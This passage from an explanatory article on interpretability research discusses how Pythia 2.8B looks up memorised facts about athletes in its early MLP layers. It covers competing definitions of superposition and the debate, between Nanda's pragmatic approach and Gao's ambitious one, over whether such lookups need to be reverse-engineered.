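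The Google DeepMind team sees two problems with searching for this kind of organisation. Rejecting one hypothesis leaves many similar ones, which are often harder to test. The team also questions how useful it would be to learn that a lookup resembles bagging if its intermediate states still mean nothing.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, proposed a more systematic search. He suggested retraining MLP layers 2 to 6 to change the sport the model recalls for one athlete, while penalising changes to the weights, and then recording which weights changed. Repeating this for many athletes might show how widely the model spreads each fact. Nanda replied that training might leave the old fact in place and add a new one in another layer that cancels it out. If so, the experiment would be no better than a ROME edit at locating the original fact.

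The team also suggests asking why a model gives an answer rather than how it does so. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an output, could help, though they wouldn't explain what the neurons do. If they traced an athlete's sport to articles about other people with similar names, for example, the model would probably be using a rule of thumb. If they traced it only to articles about that athlete, memorisation would be more likely.

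### What counts as superposition here?

Whether a network uses superposition depends on what counts as a feature, so two researchers could agree completely about what every neuron does and still disagree about superposition. If we count every memorised example as a feature, any network that stores more facts than it has neurons is in superposition by definition. This would include the hand-built network with 33 neurons, although only two of them are active at a time. If we count only the macrofeatures that determine the answer, the athlete task has just three features, one per sport, and no superposition, however mixed the neurons' responses are.

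Shi and colleagues' definition, which requires that a decoder can recover each feature, only partly solves the problem. Pythia's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions and there are only 1,500 athletes, so a linear decoder could probably pick out any one of them, whether or not the model uses that information. Using tens of thousands of names would make the test better. The experimenter would also have to show that changing the recovered direction changes the model's answers about that person.

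Nanda and colleagues admit that it is hard to define what studying superposition in a real language model means. Their best working definition was studying a circuit they expected to be highly distributed, to serve a purpose and to compress information. Their experiments support the claims about distribution and purpose, but not the one about compression. They expect Pythia 2.8B has stored more than 50,000 facts, about as many as there are neurons in the five lookup layers, but they studied only 1,500, which they call a weakness of the analysis.

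Sparse autoencoders don't settle what counts as a feature either. The forum user stefanhex points out in *stefanhex's shortform* that they might reconstruct activations well because the data form clusters. If so, an ordinary clustering method should do about as well. The latents might then stand for groups of similar examples, and good reconstruction alone would be little evidence that the model combines separate features.

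Nanda and colleagues expected an autoencoder to find features for first names, surnames and sports in the lookup layers, and perhaps for individual athletes if the autoencoder were extremely wide. They didn't expect many meaningful features for groups of athletes. They thought that even a complete list of features wouldn't explain the lookup. If the features don't line up with neurons, a researcher may have to understand every neuron in a layer to see how the layer turns one set of features into another.

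### The case for leaving the lookup closed

Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to treat the early MLP layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector, much as the embedding table turns a single token into one. Researchers would then study which attributes the vector contains and how later layers use them.

The team considers it reasonable to describe the early layers as a lookup table because the description applies only to the names of known entities. Describing a whole language model this way would be useless, because there are far too many possible texts. The early layers are also largely insensitive to the text before an athlete's name, so they can do little at that position except add facts. The team expects most of the computation that matters for questions about a model's behaviour to happen in the middle and late layers.

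The team mentions the risk that researchers could overlook something the box adds. Researchers can partly check for this by measuring how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts account for. But a fact that rarely matters in ordinary text would hardly affect this measure, even if it mattered a great deal in a particular situation.

Guo and colleagues' experiments support the advice, at least for changing facts. Knowing which layers look up the athletes was enough to make changes that carried over to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers didn't need to explain individual neurons.

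Chan takes a similar position. He hopes that no interesting reasoning in a model depends heavily on memorisation that people can't interpret. If so, researchers might recognise the circuits behind a dangerous capability without knowing how the model stores the facts it uses, or even what all those facts are. His hope for fully reverse-engineering models rests mostly on uses that don't require explaining recall. For anyone who still wants to study recall, he suggests more toy models of memorisation.

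In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and said researchers should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders. He still rated the circuit analysis highly, but had seen little work that built on it.

Nanda's team has since moved further from its original goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of November 2025, it gives up on completely reverse-engineering networks and recommends work that researchers can test on concrete tasks. The team thinks that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. It is willing to ignore this tail, which would presumably include pure lookup, or merely limit its effects. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarises Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious vision of the field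 is "probably dead".

The team wants some reverse-engineering to continue, as one bet among many. But the team is more sceptical than Chan about toy models, because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable models.

### The case for opening it

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares it to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, but a debugger shows much more of what is happening and can reveal false assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed. Gao also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if researchers understand why it works.

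As evidence of progress, Gao cites networks that his team trained to have sparse circuits. The team can explain simple behaviours in these networks using about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. An earlier explanation of a similarly complex behaviour in an ordinary model needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. It isn't clear that sparse training would help explain how models recall facts, because a simple behaviour may follow a rule that fits into a small circuit, and an arbitrary list of names and sports has no such rule.

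A commenter on Gao's post objects that models contain far too much detail about the world for any person to hold in mind. The commenter adds that studying only the details relevant to one question wouldn't solve the problem, because something elsewhere in the model might invalidate the answer. Memorised facts are an example of such detail. But a researcher could understand how a network stores facts without knowing all of them, just as someone can understand how a phone book works without reading every entry.

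The organisers of the random-pair challenge want this kind of understanding. They expect that memorised facts, rather than general circuits, account for much of the information in a language model's weights, and one of them says he especially wants to be able to find the facts. If a layer contains both facts and general rules, knowing what stored facts look like in the weights could help researchers separate the two, whereas treating the layer as a closed box would leave them mixed. *Compressed Computation* (2025) makes the related point about superposition that circuits can look inscrutably mixed without a good theory of how networks compute.

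Researchers can probably study what a model has stored about Michael Jordan, or how it uses that information, without knowing how the lookup works internally. They do need to examine its internals to learn whether it computes in superposition. Nanda and colleagues largely gave up on that question after six to seven months of full-time work. They suspect that the mechanism may be fundamentally uninterpretable, but say they are nowhere near ruling out an explanation. They would still welcome one, because it could teach general lessons about computation in superposition.
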